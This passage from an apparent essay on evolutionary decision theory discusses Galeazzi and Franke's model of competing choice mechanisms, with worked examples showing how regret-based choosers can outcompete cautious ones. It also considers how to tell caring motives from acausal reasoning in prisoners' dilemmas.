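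Most models cannot test whether selected cooperators follow a different decision theory or simply care, because they hold either decision rules or preferences fixed. Alger and Weibull let preferences evolve among people who all choose rationally, and Topper let decision rules compete among agents who all want points. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2017) let both vary. They study competition between "choice mechanisms", each of which combines a way of representing a decision to oneself with a method for choosing an act based on that representation.

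They also change the environment. In standard models, behaviour usually evolves in a single game. In *Smart Representations*, the mechanisms compete across many different games, so a mechanism's success depends on its overall performance. Galeazzi and Franke's main result is that animals or people who represent their options in terms of regret can have an evolutionary advantage, even though regret differs from actual fitness. Regret is the difference between what an act yields and what the best available act would have yielded.

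An invented example with two games shows how this can happen. In the first, two animals each chase either a deer or a rabbit, and they catch the deer only if both chase it. In the second, each goes to a fruit tree or a bush, and the tree is much better for an animal that has it to itself. Each number is how many offspring the animal making the choice has.

| Choice | If the partner does the same | If the partner does the other thing |
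|---|---|---|
| Chase the deer | 8 | 0 |
| Chase the rabbit | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the tree | 3 | 9 |
| Go to the bush | 4 | 4 |

Suppose neither animal knows what its partner will do, and every animal chooses the act whose worst result is least bad. Cautious animals judge results by offspring. They chase the rabbit, which gives them at least 1 offspring, while the deer could give them 0. They go to the bush, which gives them at least 4, while the tree could give them 3. Regretful animals judge results by regret, which is how much worse off they are than if they had chosen the other act. They chase the deer, because their regret is then at most 1, while chasing the rabbit could leave them with a regret of 7. They go to the tree because their regret is at most 1 there, while it could be 5 at the bush.

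If the two games are equally common, cautious animals average 2.5 offspring whoever their partner is. Regretful animals average 4.5 with a cautious partner and 5.5 with one of their own kind, so they take over. Neither game alone would give this result. With only deer and rabbits, a rare regretful animal does worse than the cautious ones because it chases the deer alone. With only trees and bushes, regretful animals crowd the trees once they are common, and a rare cautious animal then does better.

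The cautious animals represent their fitness accurately but still die out because their decision rule is too timid. Whether a want is useful depends on the decision rule that goes with it, so we can't assume that selection makes animals want exactly what raises their fitness.

The regretful animals' success doesn't prove that they feel regret, either. Suppose a third kind of animal represents offspring accurately and treats its partner's two possible acts as equally likely. It values the deer at 4 and the rabbit at 1, and the tree at 6 and the bush at 4, so it makes the same choices as the regretful animals. Algebra shows that, except in ties, it always will when there are two acts and two possible circumstances.

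A third option can distinguish them. Suppose one feeding ground yields 10 in wet weather and nothing in dry, a second yields nothing in wet weather and 8 in dry, and a third yields 4 in either. An animal that treats wet and dry weather as equally likely goes to the first, which averages 5. A regretful animal goes to the third, because its greatest possible regret there is 6, compared with 8 at the first and 10 at the second.

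This kind of regret comes from ordinary uncertainty, not from acausal links. The model is relevant to Barta's dispute with Perplexed because wants and rules can substitute for each other in it, but it does not make either of their explanations more likely.

### From selection to mechanism

A modeller who knows that a behaviour spread by natural selection may infer that those who had it differed from others in some heritable way and left more descendants in the conditions of the time. She can often estimate how much they gave up and how much others gained. If she only wants to know how common helping will be in those conditions, she can model every mother as Ruth or every mother as Clara, whichever makes the mathematics easier.

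She needs other evidence to learn what the mothers value, how they choose, or what they will do in new conditions. If they are birds, she might put a stranger's chick in the nest, or play a recording of begging calls beside an empty nest. If a mother brings food to the recording, her feeding depends on the sound, not on a calculation about a chick's welfare.

For people, she could vary whom the decision helps separately from whether the other person reasons in the same way. Suppose a prisoner knows that his accomplice, a close friend, will toss a coin to decide whether to testify. His own choice then has no acausal link to his friend's. In another case, he dislikes his accomplice but knows that the accomplice reasons exactly as he does.

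| The prisoner's motive | Friend who tosses a coin | Disliked accomplice who reasons alike |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about his friends | stays silent | testifies |
| Is selfish but gives weight to acausal links | testifies | stays silent |
| Hates betraying anyone | stays silent | stays silent |
| Is selfish and considers only effects | testifies | testifies |

Real prisoners may have several of these motives at once, and few people could be certain that someone else reasons exactly as they do. A prisoner might also stay silent out of a habit formed among people who punished informers. To find out why he stayed silent, the modeller would have to learn about his upbringing as well as his choices.
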